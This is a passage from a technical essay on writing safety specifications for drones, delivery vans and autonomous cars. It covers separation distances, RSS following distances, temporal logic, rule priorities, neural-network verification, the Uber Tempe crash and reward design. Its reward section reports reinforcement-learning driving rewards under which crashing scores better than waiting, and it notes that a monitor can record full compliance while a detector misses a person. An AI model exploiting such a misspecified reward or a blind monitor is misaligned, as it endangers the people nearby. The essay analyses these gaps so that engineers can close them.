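The differences in the last column were not statistically significant, so the standards committee could choose on other grounds. It chose the second candidate, which has no time limit and works with sensors that have a range of only 2 nautical miles. At a closing speed of 100 metres per second, a drone at the boundary it defines is less than seven seconds from the other aircraft. The avoidance system in the simulation therefore issued its warnings 30 seconds before the drone would cross the boundary.

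The simulation is good evidence that the larger boundary was unnecessary for these encounters. It is weaker evidence of how many near collisions would happen in practice, because it assumed perfect sensors and a remote pilot who always followed the system's guidance three seconds after each decision. Both are assumptions in W, in the notation of the first section. Serres listed the effect of sensor noise as future work.

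### Small drones near the ground

For small drones, such as those that deliver parcels, the panel settled on different values again, 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically. A 450-foot vertical separation would extend below the ground for a drone flying at 400 feet. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reported in May 2017 that, because radar coverage is poor at low altitude, the researchers used satellite-navigation logs from crop-spraying pilots to learn where aircraft fly there, and then ran millions of simulated encounters. One of the researchers compared the resulting risk to that of nuclear power plants. But the modelling left out the areas around airports, where aircraft most often fly low.

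Weinert, Campbell and colleagues (2018), in *Well-Clear Recommendation for Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems Based on Unmitigated Collision Risk*, based their recommendation on the risk of collision before any avoidance system responds. ASSURE's *Validate sUAS Well Clear Requirements*, which describes an FAA-sponsored project, notes that nobody had yet assessed the distances from such simulations "holistically" against the right-of-way rules, the limits of real sensors, the needs of remote pilots and what other pilots would accept. Unifly (2026), which supplied traffic-management software to the project, reported in January that its services could support the established distances when surveillance and communications were good enough. The researchers also explored shorter horizontal distances under specific conditions. As a supplier, Unifly has an interest in reporting that its services work,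 and the result depends on a data connection, which the delivery van's engineers already have reason to distrust.

An FAA advisory committee, the UAS BVLOS ARC (2022), judged the existing definitions of "well clear" "not safe or feasible" below 500 feet and recommended using "adequate separation" instead. The required distance would depend on the acceptable level of collision risk for the airspace. A drone could then fly close to a power line, where few aircraft go, without the margin it needs elsewhere. But "adequate separation" is also undefined, so engineers would still have to work out a number for each type of airspace.

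The committee also estimated how well human pilots follow the old rule. A pilot detects about 70% of the aircraft in view but can see only about a quarter of the surrounding airspace from a typical cockpit, so would spot 0.7 × 0.25 = 17.5% of surrounding aircraft. This estimate is rough because it assumes that other aircraft are equally likely to approach from any direction. Detection was also poor in a flight experiment that the committee cites, where pilots on their landing approach spotted a small drone in 12 of 40 possible cases, and in only 3 of 22 when it was hovering.

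Anyone specifying a drone "equivalent" to a pilot therefore has to decide whether it should match what the rule requires or what pilots achieve. Regulators would hold drones to a standard that people rarely meet if they required full compliance with the rule, but accepting pilots' actual performance would mean writing into law a failure rate that nobody had to acknowledge before.

American regulators are now deciding who should give way. FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) sets out a proposal that gives drones the right of way over crewed aircraft, with four exceptions. A drone would have to yield if the other aircraft is broadcasting its position, if it is taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, if they are in the controlled airspace around busier airports, or if they are over the most densely populated areas. At first sight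 this is easy to program:

yield if (broadcasting or taking off or landing or in controlled airspace or over dense population).

The drone can check its own location on a map. But the proposal would require drones to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting in only two places, the controlled airspace and the densest areas. Elsewhere, a drone might have to yield to a non-broadcasting helicopter leaving a hospital roof without being able to detect it, unless another rule keeps drones away from the heliport. Jackson and Zave would reject a condition the drone can't detect, because the machine and its environment don't share it.

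Broken equipment creates a second difficulty. If a crewed aircraft's transmitter fails without warning, its pilot expects the drone to yield because he or she thinks the aircraft is still broadcasting, but the drone continues because it receives no signal. The FAA asked the public whether such devices should alert the pilot when they stop working. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments on the original proposal discussed the right of way, and many objected to its complexity or to making crewed aircraft yield. According to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026), the final rule was still under government review on 3 December, four days before the legal deadline.

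### A provable following distance

Road traffic law uses vague phrases, such as requiring drivers to take "reasonable care" and leave enough room to stop. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving systems, proposed a mathematical interpretation of the law called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). Sogokon and colleagues list its five rules. A vehicle must not hit another from behind, must not cut in recklessly, must treat the right of way as given by others rather than taken, must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if it can do so without causing another.

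The first rule becomes a minimum following distance. Suppose the delivery van is following a car, both travel at 15 metres per second, and the car suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The van takes half a second to respond. In the worst case, it was speeding up at 3 metres per second squared during that time, so it covers

15 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² = 7.875 metres

and reaches 16.5 metres per second. It then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. The van's brakes can manage 5 on a dry road, but the formula uses the least braking that the engineers are willing to promise. From 16.5 metres per second, the van needs another 16.5²/(2 × 4) = 34.0 metres to stop.

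The car, meanwhile, brakes at 8 metres per second squared and stops after 15²/(2 × 8) = 14.1 metres. The van can use that distance as well, because the car has moved out of it. The minimum gap is therefore

7.9 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 metres.

In general, with v for the van's speed, u for the car's speed, t for the response time, a for the van's greatest acceleration, b for its promised braking and B for the car's hardest braking, the formula is

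d = vt + ½at² + (v + at)²/2b − u²/2B.

If the result is negative, the required gap is zero. While the van has at least this gap, it may drive as it likes within its acceleration limit. When the gap shrinks to d, it must respond within half a second and then brake at b or harder. If it always does so and the car never brakes harder than B, the van will not run into the car. This is a proof of the form W, S ⊢ R, and it is useful because an engineer can check the gap ten times a second, on the road or in a simulator. The result also agrees with the Highway Code, which recommends a gap of at least two seconds, or 30 metres at this speed.

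The proof doesn't provide the values. The next table gives the gap for the same van and car under different assumptions.

| Situation | Van's braking (m/s²) | Car's braking (m/s²) | Minimum gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, level road | 4 | 8 | 27.8 m |
| 10% downhill slope | 3 | 7 | 37.2 m |
| Car hits an obstacle and stops dead | 4 | No limit | 41.9 m |
| Slippery road under the van only | 2 | 8 | 61.9 m |
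| Slippery road under both | 2 | 2 | 19.7 m |

The gap in the last row is correct, though smaller than on a dry road, because a car that takes 56 metres to stop leaves the van plenty of room. But an engineer who relies on this figure assumes that the car has no better tyres than the van and won't reach a dry patch first. If it does, the van needs more than three times the distance.

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, was meant to bring some order to these choices. It lists the assumptions about other road users that a model of this kind must make in common situations, such as how hard the vehicle in front may brake or how fast a pedestrian may move. It doesn't set the values, so two manufacturers can both follow the standard while one assumes the car in front brakes at up to 6 metres per second squared and the other assumes 10, giving minimum gaps of 23 and 31 metres. An assessor can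 at least see where they disagree, which would be much harder if the assumptions appeared only in the software.

### Physics that the formula leaves out

In a 2019 paper, *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast examined how the formula holds up on real roads. Weast worked for Intel, which owned Mobileye, so the critique came partly from inside. They accepted the proof but showed how much it depends on slopes, bends, tyres, brakes and the road surface, all of which can change while a vehicle is braking. The van might begin to brake on dry asphalt and slide onto wet leaves a second later. To keep the guarantee in every such case, it would always have to assume the worst conditions and leave a gap of 60 metres or more. Other drivers would keep moving into the gap, and the van would keep dropping back.

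Koopman and colleagues also found that the original formula can miss collisions when the follower has the better brakes, because it compares only where the two vehicles finally stop. Suppose a vehicle with guaranteed braking of 8 metres per second squared follows a loaded lorry that can manage only 4. With the other values unchanged, the formula gives a negative number, so the required gap is zero. But the follower keeps accelerating for half a second while the lorry brakes, and it closes by 2.4 metres before it slows to the lorry's speed. Starting bumper to bumper, it would hit the lorry long before either had stopped. The researchers extended the equation to cover collisions partway through braking.

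To avoid excessive caution, they divided the operational design domain into small parts, each with its own values. The van could use one gap on dry, level streets and another on wet hills, and the proof would hold within each part. The uncertain step is then recognizing that conditions have changed, which poses the same difficulty for the van as measuring grip. Mobileye argued that regulators should set the values. A regulator can publish a figure for the hardest braking of a normal car, but it can't know how much grip a particular van has at a given moment.

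Sogokon and colleagues report another objection, that the rules aim to ensure that the vehicle doesn't cause an accident, rather than that no accident happens. If a driver cuts in 10 metres ahead of the van and brakes hard, the van may hit the car without having broken the rule on following distance. Mobileye argued that no stronger guarantee is possible, since a car hemmed in on all sides cannot escape a nearby driver determined to hit it. RSS also requires the vehicle to avoid an accident when it can. This reply is fair as a defence of the guarantee but less convincing as a definition of safety, because a van can injure people without being to blame, and a manufacturer that counted only blameworthy collisions would have no reason to learn from the rest.

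### A traffic rule in temporal logic

The following distance is a condition on one moment. Many rules concern the order of events, or how soon one must follow another. Engineers can write these in temporal logic, which adds a few symbols to ordinary logic. If p is a statement such as "the van is stopped", then

- □ p means that p is true now and always will be;
- ◇ p means that p will be true at some time;
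- p U q means that p stays true until q becomes true, and that q does become true.

With a time limit, ◇[0,5] p means that p will be true within five seconds. The earlier requirement that the van must move off or ask for help soon after the reason for a stop has ended becomes

□ (reason ended → ◇[0,5] (moving or help requested)).

Without the time limit, no test could show that the van had broken the rule, because the van might still move off after the test ended.

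Sogokon and colleagues describe an attempt to formalise a German rule on overtaking, under which a driver moving into the left lane must not endanger anyone coming up from behind. In temporal logic, this might read

□ (changing to the left lane → gap to following vehicle ≥ d).

Writing the rule in logic is easier than deciding what "endangered" means, which the researchers had to do first. They called this step concretisation. Suppose the van is doing 15 metres per second and a speeding car approaches in the left lane at 20. If d is the gap from RSS, with the car as the follower, the van must wait until the car is at least 54 metres behind. Alternatively, drivers could count as endangered only if they have to brake harder than 3 metres per second squared to match the van's speed. A driver who reacts within one second then needs only 5 + 5²/(2 × 3), or about 9 metres. Both readings are reasonable,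 but on a busy road the first might keep the van behind a parked lorry for several minutes.

"Changing" is also unclear, although a driving examiner interprets it without noticing the ambiguity. If the condition applies only when a wheel crosses the line, the van can pull out in front of a car that is closing fast, as long as the gap is large enough at that instant. If it applies until the van has settled in the new lane, a driver behind can make the van break the rule by accelerating halfway through the change.

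Some rules also refer to the person who has gone. A requirement for European trains specifies that after an emergency stop command, the brakes stay on until the train is standing still and the driver has acknowledged the event. As a formula, this is

□ (emergency stop → (brakes on U (standing still and driver acknowledged))).

Without a driver, nobody can give the acknowledgement, so the train can never satisfy the formula once the brakes have come on. Somebody has to decide what the acknowledgement was for. If it ensured that a person had looked for the cause before the train moved again, deleting the requirement would make the formula satisfiable but remove that protection.

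Formalising a whole rulebook in this way would be a huge task. The British Rules of the Air run to about 15,000 words, and the team that Sogokon and colleagues describe formalised three short passages, on aircraft meeting head-on, turns near an aerodrome and permission to taxi. The team then used a model checker, a program that searches every possible behaviour of a simplified model, to test whether a simulated uncrewed aircraft obeyed them. The result is only as good as the translation and the model, so even a perfect proof gives false confidence if the rule was mistranslated.

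The choice of logic also limits which requirements engineers can state. The formulas above describe what happens in a single run of events, so they cannot express "it must always be possible for the van to reach a safe place to stop", which concerns what the van could do. A temporal logic that covers branching futures can express it. An engineer who knew only the first kind of logic might instead write "the van eventually stops in a safe place", which is a different and less useful requirement.

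### When two rules conflict

In temporal logic, the earlier requirements about the ambulance and the customer at the locker become

□ (ambulance waiting → ◇[0,10] moving) and □ (customer at locker → stopped).

A program can check whether a set of formulas contradicts itself. This pair passes because the van can obey both as long as an ambulance and a customer never arrive together. To find the conflict, engineers must check whether the van has a permitted response to *every* sequence of events in the street, a stricter property that computer scientists call realisability. This check takes far more computation, and its result depends on W. If W included the assumption that customers always step back within ten seconds when asked, the check would find no conflict, but one could still occur in the street when a customer didn't step back.

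The rules at sea contain a similar conflict. A ship must normally give way to another crossing from its right, and hold its course and speed when another is crossing from its left. These duties don't conflict when only two ships meet, but a ship with one crossing from each side may have to do both at once. Rule 2 covers this case by referring to special circumstances, which leaves the decision to the officer on the bridge.

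In 2019 Andrea Censi and colleagues, who worked on driverless cars, proposed settling conflicts between rules in advance with a "rulebook", a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule has a measure of how badly a planned route violates it, with zero meaning no violation. The software compares two routes on the highest-ranking rule first and considers a lower rule only if the routes are equal on every rule above it.

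Suppose a lorry is blocking the van's lane, and its driver might step out at any moment. The van has three options.

| Rule | Wait | Cross the solid line | Squeeze past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 1 metre from anywhere a person may step out | 0 | 0 | 0.5 m too close |
| Don't cross a solid line | 0 | 0.8 m over | 0 |
| Don't delay traffic | 20 vehicle-minutes | 0 | 0 |

If the rules rank in the order shown, the first eliminates squeezing past and the second eliminates crossing the line, so the van waits. If delay ranks above solid lines, the van crosses. If the first rule ranks last, the van squeezes past the lorry. Only the order of the rules differs between these cases. When someone at the remote centre lets the van cross the line, they are in effect swapping the order of two rules for that occasion.

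A strict order can also produce absurd results. If the rule against crossing solid lines ranks above avoiding delay, the van will block the street all day rather than put a wheel one centimetre over the line. Engineers can allow small violations, or merge the two rules into one score in which, for example, 10 centimetres over the line counts the same as five vehicle-minutes of delay, but then they must justify that equivalence. Rules in a rulebook can also remain unranked, which is appropriate when nobody has agreed on their order. The van must still act, however, so whoever programs the tie-break decides which rule it follows.

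The law sets part of the order of priority. A police officer's signal overrides a traffic light, and the EU regulation described earlier forbids systems from weighing people by personal characteristics. But legislators have never had to decide whether avoiding delay can justify crossing a solid line, because they could leave that to drivers and occasionally to a magistrate. Unless a regulator steps in, the manufacturer will decide, and a manufacturer that sells fast deliveries has a reason to give avoiding delay a high priority. Nobody could inspect the priorities of ten thousand couriers, but an approval authority could examine a written order and ask residents what they think of it.

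### Testing against written rules

A rule in testable form also helps engineers find faults, as an experiment with older robots illustrates. A team at Carnegie Mellon University spent a decade feeding unexpected inputs to more than 25 autonomous systems. Tests of this kind usually look only for software crashes. In 2021, Zizyte, Hutchison and colleagues reported in *The Importance of Safety Invariants in Robustness Testing Autonomy Systems* the other faults they found by checking invariants, which are conditions that must hold throughout a run.

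The researchers replayed recordings of a robot's internal messages, altering single values such as a speed or an angle, and checked the robot's behaviour against limits on speed, joint angles and response times. Only these checks revealed 22 of the 27 faults in System A, an uncrewed ground vehicle, and 9 of the 34 faults across four open-source robots. System A was the only mature system that came with a concrete safety specification, which fits the idea that a fuller specification exposes more faults. But the comparison is weak evidence because the systems were very different and the team counted faults differently in the two groups.

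The individual faults are more persuasive because they show how a simple rule can go wrong in code. One drone kept its speed within the limit in each of two directions but exceeded it overall. If the van had a limit of 15 metres per second and moved east at 12 and north at 12, it would pass both checks while travelling at 17. Several robots broke their speed limits when they received a negative number, perhaps because a programmer had checked only that the speed was below the maximum. A value of minus 30 would pass that check and send the van backwards at twice its limit.

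The checks on System E, a robot that assists people, showed that its arm could strike its own body. The team reported the fault, but the developers didn't fix it. The arm later hit the body, damaging the gripper beyond repair.

Most of the systems had no testable safety specification, so the researchers wrote simple invariants from manuals and normal behaviour. For example, they treated a message as late if it took three times the longest normal interval. Such guesses found real faults, including possible infinite loops. But an invariant based on normal behaviour also accepts any faults in that behaviour. If the van has always passed parked cars at 54 km/h, an invariant based on its records would allow that speed even where the van should slow down.

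### Language models as drafters

Writing formal rules takes scarce expertise, but language models can now produce a first draft from ordinary text. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a promising use of the models, which can extract requirements from documents, translate them into formal statements and look for missing assumptions. The paper recommends that engineers treat a model as an assistant, not as an authority on whether its own drafts are right. They should check that each draft has correct syntax, consistent types (so that nobody compares a speed with a distance) and no contradictions, that it links clearly to the original requirement, and that it agrees with how the system has been observed to behave.

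These checks catch many mistakes, but a plausible misreading can pass them all. Take the requirement that the van must stay stopped while a locker is open. A model might draft

□ (locker open → ◇ stopped)

instead of

□ (locker open → stopped).

The first formula allows the van to drive off with a customer's arm in the locker, as long as the van eventually stops. Yet the formula has correct syntax and types, contradicts nothing, refers to the right things, and is consistent with every recording in which the van behaved properly.

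An engineer can expose this error by having two models, or a model and a person, translate the same sentence independently. A program can then check whether the two formulas are equivalent and, if not, produce a sequence of events that satisfies one but not the other. In this case, the sequence might be "locker open, van moves for two seconds, van stops". Someone who can't read temporal logic can easily judge whether that should be allowed. The method fails when both translators misread the sentence in the same way, as two similar models may.

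Even a low error rate matters when there are many rules. Suppose a model translates 97% of requirements correctly, and the checks catch nine out of ten of its mistakes. In a specification with 400 requirements, the model makes about 12 mistakes, and one or two go undetected. The chance that the checks catch every mistake is 0.997⁴⁰⁰, or about 30%. The developer also has to measure the model's accuracy on the developer's own rules, since a model that translates "stop at the red light" perfectly may do worse with "unless told otherwise". If experts translate 200 of the van's requirements by hand and find that the model got six wrong, the true error rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

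Even when a rule is correctly translated into a formula, the van relies on a detector to determine whether a condition such as "customer at locker" is true. If the detector misses a customer kneeling to pick up a parcel, the van can drive away while its monitor records that it has obeyed every rule.

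## Specifying the parts of a system that are learned from data

The van's rules depend on its detector, so the specification has to cover the detector too. Nobody can directly program an obvious requirement like "detect every pedestrian", because that would mean writing down which combinations of numbers in a camera image show a person. One frame from a high-definition camera contains about 6.2 million numbers (1,920 × 1,080 pixels with three colour values each).

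### Data in place of a definition

Engineers supply examples instead of written rules. Annotators draw a box around each pedestrian in many pictures, and a training program adjusts a neural network until its boxes mostly match theirs. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) treats these examples as the component's specification. Each example gives the right output for one input, and the network has to produce outputs for all the inputs the examples don't cover.

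The annotators' instructions are then the closest thing to a written definition of "pedestrian". They have to specify whether to draw a box around a child on a scooter, a shop-window dummy, or a pair of legs visible under a lorry. If they tell annotators to skip anyone who is more than half hidden, a detector loses no marks for missing a child whose head is all that shows above a car bonnet.

The choice of pictures matters just as much. Engineers can sample from the conditions they expect, which produces thousands of pictures of adults on pavements and hardly any of people lying in the road. Or they can list features, such as rain, darkness and wheelchairs, and collect pictures of every combination. Twenty yes-or-no features have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations, so 100 pictures of each would total about 105 million. Rueß and Burton consider both methods prohibitively expensive for many settings.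 Engineers can save effort by grouping similar scenes and taking a few from each group, but they need a good measure of similarity.

Test pictures usually come from the same collection as the training pictures, with boxes drawn under the same instructions. A good test result therefore shows that the network has learned what the collection contains, but not how well it detects people whom the collection leaves out.

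Networks also follow their specification less strictly than ordinary software does. When a conventional program gives the wrong answer in a specified case, programmers fix it as a bug, but developers expect that a trained network may get some of its own training examples wrong. A tiny change to a picture, in some experiments a single pixel, can also change the output completely. Engineers therefore need requirements for the detector's performance as well as examples.

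### Requirements for a detector

Rueß and Burton propose deriving these requirements from the rest of the system. Let S be the set of safe situations. Engineers work out which reports from the perception software would allow the controller to keep the van in S. Computer scientists call this set the weakest precondition, written wp(controller)(S). The requirement is then

for every x in S, perception(x) ∈ wp(controller)(S).

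Whenever the van is in a safe situation, the perception software must produce a report good enough for the controller to keep the van safe. At 54 km/h the van needs 30 metres to stop, and its rule is to brake when the detector reports a person within 35 metres. If the detector can overestimate distances by 2 metres, the person may be only 33 metres away when the rule first applies. That leaves 3 metres for late detection, which the van covers in a fifth of a second, or six frames from a camera that takes 30 a second.

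The requirement depends on the controller. If engineers later limit braking to 4 metres per second squared to protect fragile parcels, the van needs 35.6 metres to stop, so even a perfect report at 35 metres comes too late.

Rueß and Burton present the method as an initial idea that needs testing on real systems. One difficulty is that x is a situation in the street, but the network receives a picture of it, and no formula lists the pictures that a situation can produce. Engineers can still set limits on how often the detector fails and test whether it stays within them.

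| What engineers specify | Possible requirement for the van | Failure that an overall average could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rate by distance | The detector reports all but 1 in 100,000 people in the path before they are 35 metres away | It finds nearby people easily but distant ones too late |
| Miss rate by group | The same limit applies separately to children, wheelchair users and people lying down | It misses one group far more often than others |
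| Length of misses | For all but 1 in 100,000 people, it never misses the same person for more than six frames in a row | It misses one person for several seconds |
| Robustness to named changes | The other limits still hold in half the light, with rain on the lens, or with the camera tilted by 3 degrees | It works only in conditions like those in the training pictures |

Suppose wheelchair users are 1% of the people in a test. A detector that finds 99.9% of people overall could still miss one wheelchair user in ten.

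A detection rate per frame is even less informative. Suppose 1,000 people each appear in 100 frames and the detector misses 100 of these 100,000 frames, so its rate is 99.9%. If the misses were independent, the chance of missing a person in seven given consecutive frames would be 0.001⁷, or 10⁻²¹. But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so if a dark coat against a dark hedge causes a miss in one frame, it will probably cause another in the next. In the worst case, all 100 misses involve the same person, who stays undetected for 3.3 seconds while the van covers 50 metres. If 100 vans each have to brake for ten people a day, a detector like this would miss one person a day.

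Clustering also makes good performance harder to prove. By the rule of three, engineers must test the network on 300,000 different people without a failure to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 100,000. More frames of the same people add little. Engineers would have to record 30 million people on ordinary streets to find 300,000 wheelchair users. They can fill such gaps with simulated pictures, but they then have to show that the network responds to simulated people as it does to real ones.

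A network N is robust, or locally ε-resilient, at a picture x if N(x′) = N(x) for every picture x′ that differs from x by less than ε. Engineers can sometimes prove this property, but it doesn't guarantee that a detector works, since one that never reports anybody is resilient at every picture. A small ε also covers faint noise in the image but not a change of coat. Requirements that name specific changes, such as rotation or stretching, are closer to what happens in the street. Rueß and Burton also suggest that successive reports should be consistent with the laws of physics. A person who was in the road a moment ago can't have vanished, so the van should keep track of them even if the detector loses them for a few frames.

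### The Uber crash in Tempe

A test car can detect someone early enough to avoid them and still hit them. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB, the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away, when the car was travelling at 71 km/h.

| Seconds before impact | Software's label for the woman | Path it predicted |
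|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Not moving |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Not moving |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the next lane and not moving |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Not moving |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Not moving, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

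The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following the lane. An "other" object got no goal, so the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's past positions, so it kept losing the evidence that the woman was walking steadily across the road.

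The software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Even if it had, it would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because she was not near a crosswalk. It could have predicted her crossing only from her movement, and only if it had kept the pedestrian label long enough. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had occasionally met people crossing this way. Uber covered such encounters in its operators' training but not in the software's specification.

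An earlier correct prediction would have let the car stop before it hit the woman. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, and its increase to 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits the car needed about 42 metres to stop. It was about 50 metres from her 2.6 seconds before the impact, but only 22 metres away when the software detected the danger. The software then delayed braking for a second, as Uber had designed it to do to guard against false alarms, and the car hit her at 63 km/h.

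Uber relied on a safety operator aboard the car to act in emergencies. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also noted that the pedestrian had crossed illegally and that drugs may have impaired her judgement. The crash therefore doesn't show how a finished driverless car would perform, but it is strong evidence of a specification gap, because the driving system reported no faults and its software handled the changing labels as designed.

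Uber changed the software to keep an object's past positions when its label changes, and to allow for people crossing anywhere. When the company ran a later version on the sensor data from the crash, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian at about 88 metres and would have begun braking more than four seconds before the original impact. This is reasonable evidence that the changes fixed this case, but Uber ran the test itself, on the crash that had prompted the changes, and the new version also included other improvements. Keeping past positions is useful beyond this case because it doesn't depend on correct labels. The van's specification could also require that a change of label never erase an object's track.

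### ACAS Xu, a network with five inputs

Learned components are much easier to specify when their inputs are a few meaningful numbers. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system that advises uncrewed aircraft when to turn. Engineers first stored its advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft computers. They then trained 45 small networks, which together need less than three megabytes, to replace the table.

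Each network covers one combination of the previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation. Its five inputs are the distance to the other aircraft, two angles and two speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice, which are a weak or strong turn to either side and "clear of conflict" (no turn needed). The system chooses the advice with the lowest score. Unlike the designers of a pedestrian detector, these engineers had a table of reference answers, and they could express "near and approaching from the left" in feet and radians.

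*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a program that can prove such statements for every input in a given range. The program searches for an input that breaks the rule, and proves the rule by showing that no such input exists. Each network has 300 internal nodes that calculate max(0, x), which passes on positive values and turns negative ones into zero. Once it is settled which nodes are passing values on, the program only has to solve linear equations and inequalities, but 300 nodes have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, possible on-off combinations.

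Reluplex avoids trying every combination of "on" and "off" nodes. It starts with provisional values, adjusts those that conflict, and splits a node into an "on" case and an "off" case only after repeated adjustments fail. It also works out the range of values each node can receive. If a node always receives a number between 2 and 5, for example, it must be on, and the program doesn't need to split it. Splitting about a tenth of the nodes often settled all the others.

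They checked ten properties, some of them on many networks.

| Property | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a set limit | 45 | Proved for 41; no answer in time for 4 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice | 36 | Proved for 1; counterexamples for 35 |
| 3. If the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
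| 4. The same, if it is straight ahead and moving away more slowly | 42 | Proved for all |
| 5. If it is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| 6. If it is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |
| 7. If vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer in time |
| 8. If vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Counterexample |
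| 9. If it is nearby and the last advice was "weak right", the advice changes to "strong left" | 1 | Proved |
| 10. If it is far away, in a different range from property 6, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Proved |

Of the 171 checks, 130 produced a proof, 36 a counterexample and 5 no answer. The counterexample to property 8 confirmed a disagreement with the original table that simulations had already shown, and the researchers expected retraining to fix it. The 35 networks that violated property 2 did so because they tend to repeat their previous advice. The researchers later judged this acceptable, so the fault was in the specification rather than in the networks.

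The proofs are stronger evidence than any number of simulated flights because they cover every input in the stated ranges. The program used rounded arithmetic, so Katz and colleagues did not claim complete mathematical certainty. The ranges can also be narrow. Property 3 applies when the aircraft are 1,500 to 1,800 feet apart and flying towards each other at 980 and 960 feet per second or more. At those speeds they would meet in less than a second, and even a strong turn changes an aircraft's heading by only 3 degrees per second. Property 3 also forbids only the advice "clear of conflict", so a network that advised turning the wrong way would satisfy it.

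None of the ten properties states that an aircraft that follows the advice will avoid a collision. To prove that, engineers would also need a model of how both aircraft move after each piece of advice, and Katz and colleagues left this to later work. The properties also don't cover errors in the five inputs, so a wrong distance from a sensor can produce the wrong advice without violating any of them.

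Larger networks are harder to verify. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that the choice between two cases at each node makes the search grow exponentially. Katz and colleagues proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) extends the approach to convolutional networks, which are widely used to process images, and still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign that the technique has potential for real-world networks. Other recent tools can handle far more than 300 nodes, but for image networks they mostly prove that small changes to one particular image leave the output unchanged.

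Faster verification would only partly help the van's engineers. Property 5 needs five ranges of numbers, but nobody knows how to write "a child is stepping into the road" as ranges for 6.2 million pixel values, so there is no equivalent statement for a program to prove.

### The reward as a specification

Engineers can also train the software that decides how to drive. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, usually in a simulator, and a formula called the reward function scores the results. Training favours the behaviour that scores highest, so the reward function is in effect a specification of good driving.

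*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 19 publications that used this method and examined ten in detail. For nine of the ten, the score of a car that drives well and then crashes halfway to its destination could be compared with that of a car that stays parked. In seven of the nine, the car that crashed scored higher.

The other two had a less obvious problem. In one of them, published by Isele and colleagues in 2018, a car learned to cross a junction. It lost 0.01 points every fifth of a second, lost 10 for a collision and gained 1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assumed that a crossing takes four seconds and that a car that never moves runs out of time after twenty. The totals are then

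- successful crossing: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8
- crash halfway: −10 − 0.1 = −10.1
- never moving: −1.

Let q be the probability of a crash. Driving and staying put earn the same average score when

0.8(1 − q) − 10.1q = −1, so q = 1.8/10.9 ≈ 0.165.

Under this reward, driving therefore beats waiting as long as fewer than about one crossing in six ends in a crash. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 110 metres. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving beat waiting when the crash rate was about 2,000 times the researchers' rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17.

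These figures depend on assumptions about speeds and distances, but no plausible change to those assumptions would close a gap this large. The designers would have to raise the collision penalty from 10 points to about 1.8 million to bring the break-even point down to one crash in a million crossings.

Designers have a reason to keep the penalty for crashes low, because a program crashes often early in training and may learn never to move if the penalty is severe. Knox and colleagues reply that developers can start with a program that already drives reasonably well, or gradually raise the penalty to its proper value during training. They stress that they don't mean to condemn the projects they reviewed, one of which was a racing game.

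In 13 of the 19 publications, the reward included points for habits that usually go with good driving, such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. All eight teams that described their design process adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. This can produce good results in the situations they tried, but it doesn't show that the reward favours safe driving in others.

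Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that designers don't have to invent exchange rates between outcomes. American officials valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose the delivery van produces $50 of benefit per hour. If deaths are the only cost counted, driving scores better than parking whenever the van causes fewer than 50/11,600,000, or 4.3 × 10⁻⁶, deaths per hour. That threshold is 43 times the EU's indicative rate. Training might produce a much safer van where safety costs little, but the reward alone doesn't require it. The limit on total harm therefore has to stay outside the reward, so that extra deliveries cannot offset the harm.

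### When one network does the driving

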